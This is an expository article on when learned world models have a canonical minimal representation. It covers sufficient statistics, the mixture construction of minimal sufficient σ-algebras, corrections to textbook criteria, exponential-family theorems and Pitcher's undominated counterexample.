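# When a learned world model has a canonical minimal representation

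## What is a canonical minimal representation of a world model?

A world model is a probability distribution, or a family of them, that an agent uses to predict its observations, together with any internal variables it uses to do so. The agent can be a person, a robot or a neural network that predicts text. *Physical AI* (2026) describes world models as "compact, queryable descriptions of how an environment can change", but compactness is a matter of degree, and a model can contain more information than its predictions need. For example, a robot that only has to predict whether a drawer will open needs to remember the latch but can forget the drawer's texture.

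A minimal representation is the smallest summary of the observations that keeps everything relevant to the predictions. It is canonical if the prediction problem alone determines it, up to relabelling and null sets (both explained below), regardless of how the model was built.

The question of when a canonical minimal representation exists is older than machine learning. Ronald Fisher introduced the central idea, sufficiency, in 1922, and Paul Halmos, Leonard Savage and Raghu Raj Bahadur had put it in its modern form by the mid-1950s. People now ask this question about neural networks, and about pairs of agents who have learned different models of the same world.

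### The vocabulary

A statistic is a function T(X) of the data X. The average, the maximum and the complete data set are all statistics. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that a statistic, unlike an ordinary random variable, is associated with a family of possible probability measures rather than just one. The family consists of a distribution P_θ for each hypothesis θ that the agent considers possible.

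The σ-algebra of the statistic T is the collection of yes/no questions about the data that someone who knows the value of T can answer. Formally, each question is represented by the set of outcomes for which its answer is yes. The collection is closed under complements and countable unions, because anyone who can answer a question can also answer its negation, and anyone who can answer every question in a list can say whether at least one has the answer yes. Older papers call a σ-algebra inside a larger one a "subfield".

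A null set is a set of outcomes with probability zero. A set can be null under one hypothesis but not another, so the null sets that matter for sufficiency are those with probability zero under every hypothesis in the family.

Fisher called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown parameter. The modern definition makes this exact by requiring that the conditional distribution of the data given the statistic T be the same under every hypothesis. An experimenter who records T and then loses the data can therefore draw a replacement data set from that distribution without knowing which hypothesis is true. Under each hypothesis, the replacement has the same distribution as the original, so T retains all the information in the data about which hypothesis is true.

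Sufficiency is easy to achieve, since the complete data set is always sufficient. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, up to null sets.

### Three flips of a coin

A coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, strictly between 0 and 1. If we flip it three times, the eight possible sequences fall into four classes by number of heads.

| Heads | Sequences | Probability of each sequence | Probability of each, given the number of heads |
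|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | (1−θ)³ | 1 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | θ(1−θ)² | 1/3 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | θ²(1−θ) | 1/3 |
| 3 | HHH | θ³ | 1 |

The last column does not depend on θ, so the count is sufficient. For example, the three sequences with one head have total probability 3θ(1−θ)², and each has a third of that, so its conditional probability given the count is 1/3 for any θ. Once an observer knows that there was one head, learning where it fell gives no more evidence about the coin's bias.

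The first flip alone is not a sufficient statistic. Given that it came up heads, the chance that the whole sequence is HHH is θ², which is 0.01 for a coin with θ = 0.1 and 0.81 for a coin with θ = 0.9. The conditional distribution depends on θ because the other two flips also carry evidence about it.

The full sequence is sufficient but not minimal, because it is not a function of every sufficient statistic. The count is sufficient but does not determine the sequence.

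The count is also minimal, meaning that it is a function of every sufficient statistic. To see why, suppose a sufficient statistic S gives the same value to two sequences x and y. Then the ratio of their probabilities can't depend on θ. That ratio is θ/(1−θ) raised to the power of the difference in their numbers of heads, so it is constant only if the difference is zero. S therefore gives different values to sequences with different counts, which means that the count is a function of S.

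The full sequence determines the answers to all 256 yes/no questions about three flips, one for each subset of the eight sequences. The number of heads determines the answers to 16 of them, one for each subset of the four classes. These 16 include "Was the number of heads odd?" but not "Was the first flip heads?"

Sufficiency requires only that the ratio between the probabilities of merged outcomes stay fixed as θ varies. The outcomes don't have to be equally likely, as sequences in the same class are in the coin example. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) uses an example with four outcomes whose probabilities are θ/3, 2θ/3, (1−θ)/3 and 2(1−θ)/3. The second outcome is twice as likely as the first whatever θ is, so an observer can merge the two without losing information about θ.

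All this concerns evidence about a parameter, but a world model is supposed to predict. For the coin, a summary preserves what matters for prediction exactly when it preserves what matters for the parameter. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) relies on this standard result, which holds for exchangeable data, meaning data whose probability does not depend on their order. Suppose an agent starts out thinking every bias equally likely. After seeing k heads in three flips, it will give the next flip a probability of (k+1)/5 of landing heads, so each of the four possible counts leads to a different prediction.

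Which minimal representation is canonical depends on the family of hypotheses the agent considers, even when the coin is the same. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works through an agent who knows that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time and starts with even odds between the two. If s is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the probability that the coin favors heads is 4^s/(1+4^s). After H or HHT, s is 1, and the agent predicts heads with probability 0.68. This agent needs only s and can forget how many flips there were. An agent who considers every bias possible predicts heads with probability 2/3 after H and 3/5 after HHT, so it has to remember the number of flips as well. An agent who is certain that the coin is fair doesn't need to remember anything.

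### Unique as information, not as coordinates

One could record the number of tails, the fraction of heads, or a different colour for each of the four classes instead of the number of heads. These functions have different values, but they all determine the answers to the same 16 questions, and we can compute each from any other. "Unique up to relabelling" means that any two minimal sufficient statistics can be computed from each other in this way.

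This is why statisticians often work with the σ-algebra rather than the statistic itself. According to *Statistics and Subfields* (1955), they are usually interested in the class of random variables that depend on the data only through the statistic, and the σ-algebra determines that class. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) reaches the same conclusion for machine learning. He shows that for a fixed prediction task with a single best answer to each input, minimal representations are unique "up to information equivalence", which leaves the choice of coordinates open.

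Even when the information in a minimal representation is unique, a neural network can encode it in many ways. A network could store the count in one neuron or spread it over a thousand, so uniqueness of information doesn't guarantee that there is a "neuron for the count". The network could also rotate or stretch the representation without losing information. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes a known result that, with perfect optimisation and infinite data, training a GPT-style model determines the representation in its next-to-last layer only up to an unknown linear transformation.

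The definition also ignores differences on null sets, which are events that every hypothesis gives probability zero. Suppose landing on its edge is such an event for the coin. A statistic with an extra value for edge landings adds no information, so it counts as the same summary as one without that value. The definition does not ignore events that are impossible under only some hypotheses. If the family included a coin with tails on both sides, a head would have probability zero under that hypothesis, and seeing one would rule the hypothesis out.

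Ignoring this detail can lead to a wrong answer. Under a common textbook test, a statistic is minimal sufficient if it merges two samples exactly when the ratio of their probability densities is the same for every θ. The coin argument above could safely use this idea because every sequence there has positive probability. For continuous data the test can fail, as Cavalcante and Patriota show with two or more draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. For each θ, they set the density to zero at a single point, choosing the points so that every possible sample is the chosen point for some θ. This doesn't change any of the distributions, because a single point has probability zero. But no two different samples now pass the ratio test together, so the complete data set counts as minimal under the test, even though the sum of the draws is already sufficient.

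### Statistics, latents and activations

The count of heads is a statistic because the observer computes it from the flips. The coin's bias is a latent variable, or latent, which is a variable in a world model that the observer doesn't see but posits to help explain the observations.

Latents belong to models, so two agents can agree on every prediction and still have different latents. Suppose one agent believes that nature picks a coin's probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1 and then flips the coin repeatedly. Another imagines an urn with one ball marked H and one marked T. Someone draws a ball, notes the letter, puts the ball back along with a new one bearing the same letter, and repeats. The urn model gives HHH a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The coin model gives it the average of θ³ over all values of θ, which is also 1/4. The two models agree on every other sequence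 of any length, so no sequence of flips could favour one over the other. But the urn model contains no θ, and the urn's contents are just a running count of the letters so far. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this indeterminacy in *Natural Latents* and credit the philosopher W. V. Quine with popularising it.

*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) restates a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti, which says that the latent parameter of an exchangeable sequence is a function of the infinite sequence of observations. With infinite data, then, the latent is itself a statistic. For the coin, it is the long-run fraction of heads. After three flips, the agent still doesn't know the bias and has only a posterior, a probability distribution over the bias given the flips. The posterior is a statistic because the flips determine it. *An Analysis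 of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability* (2022) proves that the posterior over such a latent is minimal sufficient. With a uniform prior, there are four possible posteriors after three flips, one for each possible number of heads, so the posterior carries the same information as the count.

Activations are the numbers inside a network while it processes an input. In a deterministic network they are also a statistic, since the input determines them. But the function from inputs to activations is learned in training rather than chosen, so we need experiments to find out which questions about the data can be answered from the activations. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, distinguish the world, the data and the network's internal state. They use "world model" more narrowly, for a simplified image of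 the world that a simple function, typically a linear one, can compute from the internal state. By their standard, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table has no model of the game.

Good predictions are therefore limited evidence about a network's activations. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on flips of coins with unknown biases. One network saw only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other saw biases from the whole range. On test coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's better-informed prior made its total loss over 256 predictions 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference was 2.290 bits. *Learning Source Structure* notes that this close agreement in loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A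 Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, points out that adding information to a representation changes no predictions if the output stage ignores it. A network could hold the count, or the count plus the order of the flips, and make the same predictions.

This matters to alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, because people state goals in terms of latents. For example, a person may want a machine to keep a tank of gas at a certain temperature, but the machine's model may track the states of millions of molecules instead. If both models share one smallest latent for temperature, the person can state the goal in terms of that latent, and the machine's variables determine whether the goal is met. Otherwise, there may be no faithful way to translate the goal into the machine's variables. Wentworth and Lorell look for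 conditions that guarantee that one agent's latent is a function of another's, and they call latents that meet these conditions natural.

### Existence, uniqueness and learning

Claims about "the" minimal representation tend to conflate three questions: whether one exists, whether it is unique, and whether a learner ends up with it.

Minimal sufficient statistics are unique almost by definition. If T and S are both minimal sufficient, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003), from the same MIT course, notes that getting a single σ-algebra requires including all the null sets, and the result is oddly the largest of the minimal sufficient σ-algebras. Uniqueness is not guaranteed for latents, as the coin and urn examples show.

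Even when the theory is sound, a model may fail to learn the representation it describes. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a model on sequences governed by a hidden coefficient that could be identified from the data. She did not find the coefficient in any of the internal states she tested. Tracking it would have reduced the next-token loss by only about 0.3%. When she added the coefficient as a training target, the same kind of model learned it from the same data. She calls the analysis exploratory, and it covers only one environment, but it is enough to show that a network does not necessarily represent everything that prediction needs.

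Existence is the least obvious of the three. The proof for three flips took a few lines because there were eight outcomes, each with positive probability. A minimal sufficient σ-algebra also exists for every dominated family, meaning one whose hypotheses all have densities with respect to a common σ-finite measure. Without that condition, a smallest sufficient summary may not exist.

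## When does a minimal sufficient statistic exist, and how is it built?

For a dominated family, the proof that a minimal sufficient σ-algebra exists also shows how to build one. The density ratios of each hypothesis to a single mixture of the hypotheses generate this σ-algebra.

### Four outcomes

Suppose an experiment has outcomes a, b, c and d, and the agent considers two hypotheses, P₁ and P₂. Let P* be their equal mixture.

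| Outcome | P₁ | P₂ | P* | f₁ = P₁/P* | f₂ = P₂/P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 6/5 | 4/5 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Outcomes a and b have the same ratios, so the minimal sufficient statistic merges them and keeps c and d separate. Merging a and b loses no information about which hypothesis is true, because given that one of them occurred, it was a with probability 1/3 under both hypotheses. Merging c and d would lose some of that information, because given that one of them occurred, it was c with probability 3/7 under P₁ and 1/2 under P₂.

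If we add a third hypothesis, P₃ = (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3), a statistic that merges a and b is no longer sufficient, because under P₃ an outcome known to be a or b is a with probability 3/4. The minimal sufficient statistic is then the outcome itself.

The experiment is the same as before, but the agent's list of hypotheses is longer. A longer list can split classes but never merge them, because a statistic that is sufficient for the longer list is also sufficient for the shorter one. Not every addition splits a class. For example, the hypothesis (0.25, 0.5, 0.15, 0.1) also makes b twice as likely as a, so adding it to P₁ and P₂ would leave a and b merged. If an agent keeps only the minimal statistic for P₁ and P₂ and later considers P₃, it will have discarded evidence it needs.

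### One distribution with the same null sets

An agent with finitely many hypotheses can always use their average as P*. With infinitely many, an equally weighted average may not exist. Halmos and Savage proved in 1949 that a dominated family still contains a countable list of hypotheses P_θ₁, P_θ₂, … whose mixture P* = Σ cₙP_θₙ has the same null sets as the family. The weights cₙ can be any positive numbers that add up to 1.

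Sometimes P* can be a single hypothesis. For example, it can be any normal distribution on the line when the hypotheses are all such distributions, because they have the same null sets. If the data are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, no single hypothesis can be P*, because each gives probability zero to everything above its own θ. A mixture of the hypotheses θ = 1, 2, 3, … works instead.

To prove the general result, *Sufficiency and Estimation* starts with the σ-finite measure μ that dominates the family, rescales it to a probability measure, and removes the part of the space to which every hypothesis gives probability zero. Any set that still has positive μ-measure then has positive probability under at least one hypothesis.

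For any countable list of hypotheses, define the list's gap as the largest set, as measured by μ, to which every hypothesis on the list gives probability zero. Let α be the greatest lower bound on the size of the gap over all countable lists. Some sequence of lists has gaps whose sizes approach α, and pooling those lists gives a countable list whose gap has size exactly α. If α were positive, some hypothesis in the family would give this gap positive probability, and adding it to the list would shrink the gap below α, which is impossible. So α is zero, and the mixture of the hypotheses on this list gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some hypothesis in the family.

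Without domination there may be no such list, and the construction can't start.

### The ratios are sufficient

For each θ, let f_θ be the density of P_θ with respect to P*. This is the general version of the ratios in the table. It tells us how many times more probable the data are under θ than under the mixture, and integrating it over an event B gives the probability of B:

P_θ(B) = ∫_B f_θ dP*

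Let D be the σ-algebra generated by all the f_θ. It consists of the sets {x : f_θ(x) > t} and every set that can be built from them by taking complements and countable unions.

The idea behind the proof is that, on a set of outcomes where every f_θ is constant, each hypothesis is P* multiplied by a number. This number cancels when we condition on the set, so every hypothesis has the same conditional distribution there as P*.

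For continuous data such a set may have probability zero, and then the argument needs integrals. Take any event B, and let g be its conditional probability under P*, given the answers to all the questions in D. Write 1_B for the function that equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. For any event A in D,

∫_A g dP_θ = ∫_A g f_θ dP* = ∫_A 1_B f_θ dP* = P_θ(A ∩ B)

The first and last steps use only the definition of f_θ. The middle step holds because the answers in D determine f_θ, so replacing 1_B with its conditional average g leaves the integral unchanged. The equality between the first and last expressions is the defining property of a conditional probability under P_θ. The same g is therefore the conditional probability of B under every hypothesis, as sufficiency requires.

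### Every sufficient σ-algebra contains them

Let S be any sufficient σ-algebra. For each event B, there is a function k that depends only on the answers in S and is the conditional probability of B given S under every hypothesis. Since P* is a mixture of hypotheses, k is also the conditional probability of B given S under P*. This step can fail for an arbitrary reference measure, so the recipe builds P* from members of the family.

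Let f̄_θ be the conditional average of f_θ under P*, given the answers in S. Then

P_θ(B) = ∫ k f_θ dP* = ∫ k f̄_θ dP* = ∫_B f̄_θ dP*

In the second equality, we can replace f_θ by its average because k depends only on the answers in S. In the third, we can replace k by 1_B because f̄_θ also depends only on those answers. So f̄_θ is also a density of P_θ with respect to P*. Two such densities can differ only on a null set of P*, which is null under every hypothesis. The answers in S therefore determine f_θ outside a null set.

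That null set may depend on θ, but each question in D involves only countably many θ, and a countable union of null sets is null. So S contains every question in D up to null sets, and D is minimal. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* credits this theorem to Bahadur, who wrote *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (1954) as a continuation of Halmos and Savage's work.

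### Countably many ratios are enough

D uses one ratio for every θ, and there may be uncountably many. Usually a countable selection carries the same information.

The argument uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the integral of |f_θ − f_θ′| with respect to P*. Suppose some countable set of hypotheses is dense, meaning it has members arbitrarily close in this distance to every hypothesis in the family. Then for any θ, the set contains a sequence whose ratios converge to f_θ on average, and a subsequence of these ratios converges to f_θ at almost every data point. The ratios in the countable set therefore determine all the others, up to null sets.

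Kuramochi (2018), in *Minimal sufficient positive-operator valued measure on a separable Hilbert space*, states the result in its most concrete form. If the hypotheses θ₁, θ₂, … are dense in the family and P* is their mixture, the sequence

T(x) = (f_θ₁(x), f_θ₂(x), …)

is a minimal sufficient statistic. He uses it to show that a very general class of quantum measurements has a counterpart there: each has an equivalent measurement with the least redundancy, unique up to relabelling and null sets.

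*Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation* (Lehmann and Scheffe, 1950) points out that a dense countable set exists whenever the data are finite lists of real numbers. On more complicated spaces, a dominated family can have a minimal sufficient σ-algebra but no minimal sufficient statistic.

A few hypotheses are often enough to build a minimal sufficient statistic. For coin flips, Lehmann and Scheffé's construction works with any two biases. For normal data with unknown mean and variance, it requires three hypotheses whose (mean, variance) points don't lie on a line.

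These hypotheses serve a different purpose from the ones in the mixture. For coins with biases strictly between 0 and 1, any single bias gives the same null sets as the whole family, so it can serve as P*. But its ratio to itself is always 1, so at least one more bias is needed to recover the number of heads.

### The likelihood-ratio criterion and its correction

In practice, statisticians rarely write down the mixture. They compare data points directly, using the densities p_θ with respect to whatever measure is convenient, such as length. The method goes back to Lehmann and Scheffe. Put two data points x and y in the same class if there is a positive number h, the same for every θ, such that

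p_θ(y) = h p_θ(x)

If this holds for every θ, it also holds for the mixture's density, with the same h. Dividing by the mixture's density cancels h, so x and y have the same ratios f_θ. The classes should therefore match those from the construction above.

The faulty textbook test mentioned earlier uses this comparison. It counts T as minimal sufficient if T(x) = T(y) exactly when such an h exists. Cavalcante and Patriota find the test in Schervish's *Theory of Statistics* (1995) and Wasserman's *All of Statistics* (2004), among others.

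Their counterexample alters the normal densities with mean θ and variance 1. The density for each θ is zero at a single point g(θ), and together these points cover every possible sample of n draws. One real parameter is enough for this because there are as many real numbers as points in n-dimensional space.

For any two different samples x and y, there is a θ with g(θ) = y. For that θ, the density is zero at y and positive at x, so no positive h can satisfy the equivalence condition, and each class contains only one sample.

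The trick needs uncountably many θ. With only countably many, the altered points together would form a null set and could do no harm.

The usual proof goes wrong in its use of the factorization theorem. According to that theorem, T is sufficient for a dominated family exactly when the densities have the form

p_θ(x) = g_θ(T(x)) h(x)

where h does not depend on θ. The equality holds only up to a null set, which can change with θ. The usual proof applies it at individual data points, where there is no guarantee that it holds.

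Lehmann and Scheffe avoided this mistake. They warned in 1950 that with uncountably many hypotheses, a "pathological choice" of densities could spoil the result, and they applied their comparison only to a countable dense subset. The correction therefore applies to later textbooks, which dropped this restriction, but it does not affect most textbook exercises. Building on conditions that Sato published in 1996, Cavalcante and Patriota prove that the criterion is valid if every density is a limit, in a suitable pointwise sense, of densities from one countable subfamily. This condition holds when the densities vary continuously with θ, as they do in the usual formula for the normal distribution.

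A modified criterion covers less regular cases. It assumes that T is already known to be sufficient, which is usually easy to show by factorization. T is then minimal if there is a countable set of hypotheses such that T(x) = T(y) whenever the densities at x and y are proportional across that set. The theorem requires a dominated family and some mild conditions on the spaces involved, which ordinary real-valued data and statistics satisfy.

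In the normal example, the values θ = 0 and θ = 1 are enough. With the usual densities, the ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is exp(Σxⱼ − n/2), so samples with proportional densities have equal sums. With only these two values, the altered densities cause no trouble, because they differ from the usual ones only at the points g(0) and g(1), each of which forms a class by itself.

### Countability alone does not help

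Pfanzagl proposed another criterion in 1994 that already used a countable subfamily. It applies to densities written in the factorized form g_θ(T(x)) h(x). Under this criterion, T is minimal sufficient if countably many of the functions g_θ together distinguish any two values of T.

Cavalcante and Patriota refute the criterion with the four outcomes from the previous section, whose probabilities are θ/3, 2θ/3, (1−θ)/3 and 2(1−θ)/3. Let T be the outcome itself, let h be 1 everywhere, and let g_θ be the probabilities. These probabilities are four different functions of θ, so the complete outcome is minimal by the criterion. Yet the first two outcomes can be merged without losing information about θ, and so can the last two.

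The criterion mistakenly compares probabilities without allowing for a constant factor, such as the factor of 2 between the probabilities of the first and second outcomes. Null sets are not the cause, since every outcome has positive probability.

The mixture construction removes the factor automatically. If P* is the hypothesis θ = 1/2, the four ratios are 2θ, 2θ, 2(1−θ) and 2(1−θ), which correctly merge the first two outcomes and the last two. Another probability distribution with the same null sets may not work. Cavalcante and Patriota note that the criterion still fails if the reference distribution gives each of the four outcomes probability 1/4. That distribution is not a mixture of the hypotheses, because they all make the second outcome twice as likely as the first. Pfanzagl's proof relied on an earlier theorem about one specially chosen reference distribution, but applied its conclusion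 to any reference measure.

### Minimal does not mean small

A minimal sufficient statistic can still be nearly as large as the data. The Cauchy distribution is the standard example. It has a bell-shaped density with much heavier tails than the normal distribution,

p_θ(x) = 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²))

where θ is the unknown centre. With n draws, the density of the sample under θ divided by its density under θ = 0 is the product of the n factors

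(1 + xⱼ²)/(1 + (xⱼ − θ)²)

*Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* observes that this product, as a function of θ, is the reciprocal of a polynomial of degree 2n. Its roots are the complex numbers xⱼ + i and xⱼ − i. The polynomial's values at 2n + 1 different θ determine it, and its roots then give every draw, so the minimal statistic discards only the order of the draws.

An agent who sees a thousand draws has to keep a thousand numbers if the family is Cauchy, but only one, the sum, if the family is normal with known variance, even though both families have a single unknown parameter.

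The difference comes from how the terms combine in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between θ and 0, which is a sum with one term per draw. For the normal family with variance 1, the term for draw xⱼ is θxⱼ − θ²/2. Each term is a multiple of θ plus a part that is the same for every draw, so the multiples xⱼ can be added into a single number. For the Cauchy family, each new value of xⱼ contributes a curve of a different shape, and the total can't be described with fewer numbers than there are draws.

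In 1935 and 1936, Darmois, Koopman and Pitman independently showed that, under regularity conditions, the normal family's pattern is the only one that allows a summary of fixed size. Suppose the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. If k numbers are sufficient however many draws there are, the family must be exponential, meaning that its densities have the form

p_θ(x) = h(x) exp(η₁(θ)T₁(x) + … + η_k(θ)T_k(x) − B(θ))

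The k sufficient numbers are then the totals of T₁, …, T_k over the draws. Coin flips and the Poisson, gamma and normal families all fit this form.

A short calculation shows why, in the case of two draws and a statistic T with one component. Fix a reference hypothesis θ₀, and let ℓ_θ(x) be the logarithm of p_θ(x)/p_θ₀(x). If T is sufficient, the total evidence depends on the draws only through T:

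ℓ_θ(x₁) + ℓ_θ(x₂) = F_θ(T(x₁, x₂))

Differentiate with respect to x₁, then with respect to x₂, and divide the first result by the second. The derivative of F_θ cancels, leaving

ℓ_θ′(x₁)/ℓ_θ′(x₂) = (∂T/∂x₁)/(∂T/∂x₂)

The right-hand side does not contain θ. If we hold x₂ fixed, ℓ_θ′(x₁) must therefore be a function of θ times a function of x₁. Integrating gives ℓ_θ(x) = η(θ)U(x) − B(θ), which is the exponential form. (The sketch ignores points where a divisor is zero.)

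The regularity conditions do real work:

- The range of possible data must not depend on θ. If the draws are uniform between 0 and θ, the largest draw is sufficient for any sample size, though the family isn't exponential. Cavalcante and Patriota give another case, a normal density cut off below the unknown θ, for which the mean and the smallest draw are minimal sufficient.
- The density must be smooth. Koopman and Pitman assumed that it was differentiable in both x and θ, according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971).
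- The statistic must be smooth or at least continuous, because otherwise the number of components means very little. One could interleave the decimal digits of a thousand numbers to make a single number from which all thousand can be recovered.

Dynkin approached the same question in 1951 through what he called the rank of a family. He concluded that a family of infinite rank has no non-trivial sufficient statistic at any sample size. Sorting the data has to count as trivial here, since the sorted data are always sufficient for independent draws from one distribution. Brown found in 1964 that a theorem behind the concept did not follow from its stated assumptions. Tan (1969), in *A Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on Necessary and Sufficient Statistics*, showed that the theorem holds if a certain exceptional set is countable.

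Even in an exponential family, the minimal sufficient statistic can contain more numbers than the family has parameters. Cavalcante and Patriota consider normal data with mean θ and variance cθ², where c is known. The only parameter is θ, but the minimal statistic consists of two numbers, the sum of the draws and the sum of their squares. If the agent knows only that the density is symmetric about zero, the minimal statistic is the sorted list of absolute values, which is as long as the data.

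The classical theorem covers repeated draws from a single distribution, which world models seldom deal with. Wentworth has extended it to variables X₁, …, Xₙ that are independent given the parameters but have different distributions, as when scientists estimate a physical constant from many different experiments. If a summary with D components is sufficient, all but at most D of the variables must follow the exponential form. The exceptions can have any distribution, because the summary can store them more or less directly.

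He also treats variables that influence one another, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. Exceptions then occur in groups of neighbouring variables. If each variable is independent of the rest of the model once at most m others are known, there are fewer than m²D exceptions. With a million variables, a summary of D = 10 numbers and m = 6, fewer than 360 variables can depart from the exponential form.

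Wentworth's theorems assume continuous variables, smooth functions and the existence of a small summary. They restrict what a family with such a summary can look like, but give no reason to expect that the family an agent uses will have one.

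## What goes wrong when no single measure covers all the hypotheses?

The construction in the previous section starts from one σ-finite measure that dominates the whole family. Such a measure can give positive size to only countably many disjoint sets, because the space splits into countably many pieces of finite size, and a piece of size 1, for example, has room for at most n disjoint sets of size 1/n or more. So if uncountably many hypotheses each put all their probability on a set disjoint from the others' sets, the family is undominated.

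Whenever the data determine a real-valued unknown exactly, no single measure covers all the hypotheses. Suppose a ball rolls without friction at an unknown speed, and an observer measures without error how far it goes in one second. Each hypothesis about the speed gives probability 1 to a different distance. Normally distributed measurement error, however small, would make the family dominated, because every hypothesis would have a density with respect to length.

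The same thing happens with infinite sequences of coin flips. By the law of large numbers, a coin with bias θ gives probability 1 to the set of sequences in which the fraction of heads tends to θ. These sets are disjoint for different θ, which makes the distributions for any two biases mutually singular. No finite number of flips can separate two biases strictly between 0 and 1 in this way, because both give every finite sequence positive probability.

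*A Note on Sufficiency in Coherent Models* (Basu and Cheng, 1981) points out that a family can be undominated only if there are uncountably many possible outcomes and uncountably many hypotheses. If there are countably many hypotheses, their mixture dominates them. If there are countably many outcomes, the counting measure, which gives each outcome size 1, dominates every family, and the density of an outcome is its probability.

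This problem does not arise with finite digital data. There are only countably many finite strings of symbols, even with no limit on their length, so every family of hypotheses about texts, digital images or sensor logs has a minimal sufficient σ-algebra. The problem comes from idealizing measurements as infinitely precise or records as infinitely long.

### A family with no smallest sufficient summary

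Pitcher proved that a minimal sufficient σ-algebra need not exist (*Sets of Measures not Admitting Necessary and Sufficient Statistics or Subfields*, 1957). Basu and Cheng describe a family of measures from his work that shows why.

The data are a single real number, and the events are the Borel sets, which are the sets we can build from intervals by taking complements and countable unions. There are only as many Borel sets as real numbers, but the line has more subsets than that, so some subsets are not Borel. Take a non-Borel set of positive numbers, add the mirror image −x of each member x, and call the result E. The family has one hypothesis for each real number x:

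- If x is in E, the data are x or −x, with probability 1/2 each.
- If x is not in E, the data are certain to be x.

For any one x in E, a statistic that merges x with −x but otherwise reports the data in full is sufficient, because only one distribution in the family gives either number positive probability, and it makes them equally likely. The statistic stays sufficient if a second pair from E is merged, then a third.

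Suppose there were a minimal sufficient σ-algebra M. Every real number has positive probability under some hypothesis, so the only null set is the empty set. M would therefore have to be contained in the σ-algebra of each of these pair-merging statistics, and no set in M could separate x from −x for any x in E.

Let g be the conditional probability, given the answers in M, that the data are positive. Since M is sufficient, the same Borel function g works for every hypothesis. If x is in E, then g(x) and g(−x) are equal and average 1/2, so g(x) = 1/2. If x is not in E, the data are certain to be x, so g(x) is 1 or 0. Therefore g equals 1/2 exactly on E, and E must be Borel because g is a Borel function. But E is not Borel, so M can't exist.

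An obvious candidate for the smallest summary reports |x| when x is in E and x otherwise. In an everyday sense this loses nothing, because a coin flip can replace the lost sign. But knowing when to flip the coin requires knowing whether x is in E, and E is not an event in the model. *Statistics and Subfields* defines the σ-algebra of a statistic to contain only events of the model, so that σ-algebra excludes E.

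If every subset of the line counted as an event, the candidate would be minimal sufficient. Fujii (1989), in *On the smallest pairwise sufficient subfield in the majorized statistical experiment*, recalls that a smallest sufficient statistic exists when every set is an event, each hypothesis concentrates on countably many points, and every point has positive probability under at least one hypothesis. But we generally can't count every subset as an event when the distributions are continuous. For example, we can't give every subset of the line a length that stays the same when the subset is shifted.

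### Countable and uncountable intersections

Intersecting all the sufficient σ-algebras keeps only the information common to all of them. *On the Existence of a Minimal Sufficient Subfield* (Hasegawa and Perlman, 1973) shows that the result is the minimal sufficient σ-algebra if intersections of sufficient σ-algebras are always sufficient. This condition holds in dominated families, provided that each σ-algebra includes all the null sets. It fails in Pitcher's family, where the intersection of all the pair-merging σ-algebras is not sufficient.

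Burkholder proved in 1961 that, for any family of hypotheses, the intersection of countably many sufficient σ-algebras is sufficient, with the same proviso about null sets. For two sufficient σ-algebras S₁ and S₂, the proof starts with the function that equals 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere. It takes the conditional average of this function given S₁, then the conditional average of the result given S₂, and keeps alternating. Because both σ-algebras are sufficient, each average is the same function under every hypothesis. The averages converge to a function that depends only on the events S₁ and S₂ have in common, up to null sets. This limit is the conditional probability of the original event given the intersection, and it is the same under every hypothesis.

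We can intersect a countable list of σ-algebras one at a time and then take another limit, because the limit of a sequence of measurable functions is always measurable. No sequence of steps can cover an uncountable collection. In Pitcher's family, merging countably many pairs causes no problem because every countable set is Borel, but merging all the pairs requires E to be an event.

The proviso about null sets matters even with four outcomes. Suppose a and b are possible, with probabilities that depend on the hypothesis, and c and d are impossible under every hypothesis. One statistic merges a with c and b with d. Another merges a with d and b with c. Both are sufficient, because each shows which of a and b occurred. But any event that belongs to both σ-algebras and contains a must also contain c and d, and therefore b. The σ-algebras share only the empty set and the whole space, so their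 intersection is not sufficient. Adding the null sets to both σ-algebras solves the problem, because each then contains the event {a}.

Burkholder's theorem also implies that a sufficient σ-algebra that can't be reduced further must be the smallest one, a result Fujii credits to Burkholder. Pitcher's family has no smallest sufficient σ-algebra, so every sufficient σ-algebra for it can be reduced further. To prove the general result, suppose M can't be reduced, and let S be any other sufficient σ-algebra. With the null sets included, their intersection is sufficient and lies inside M, so it must be M itself. M is therefore contained in S.

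### Adding information can destroy sufficiency

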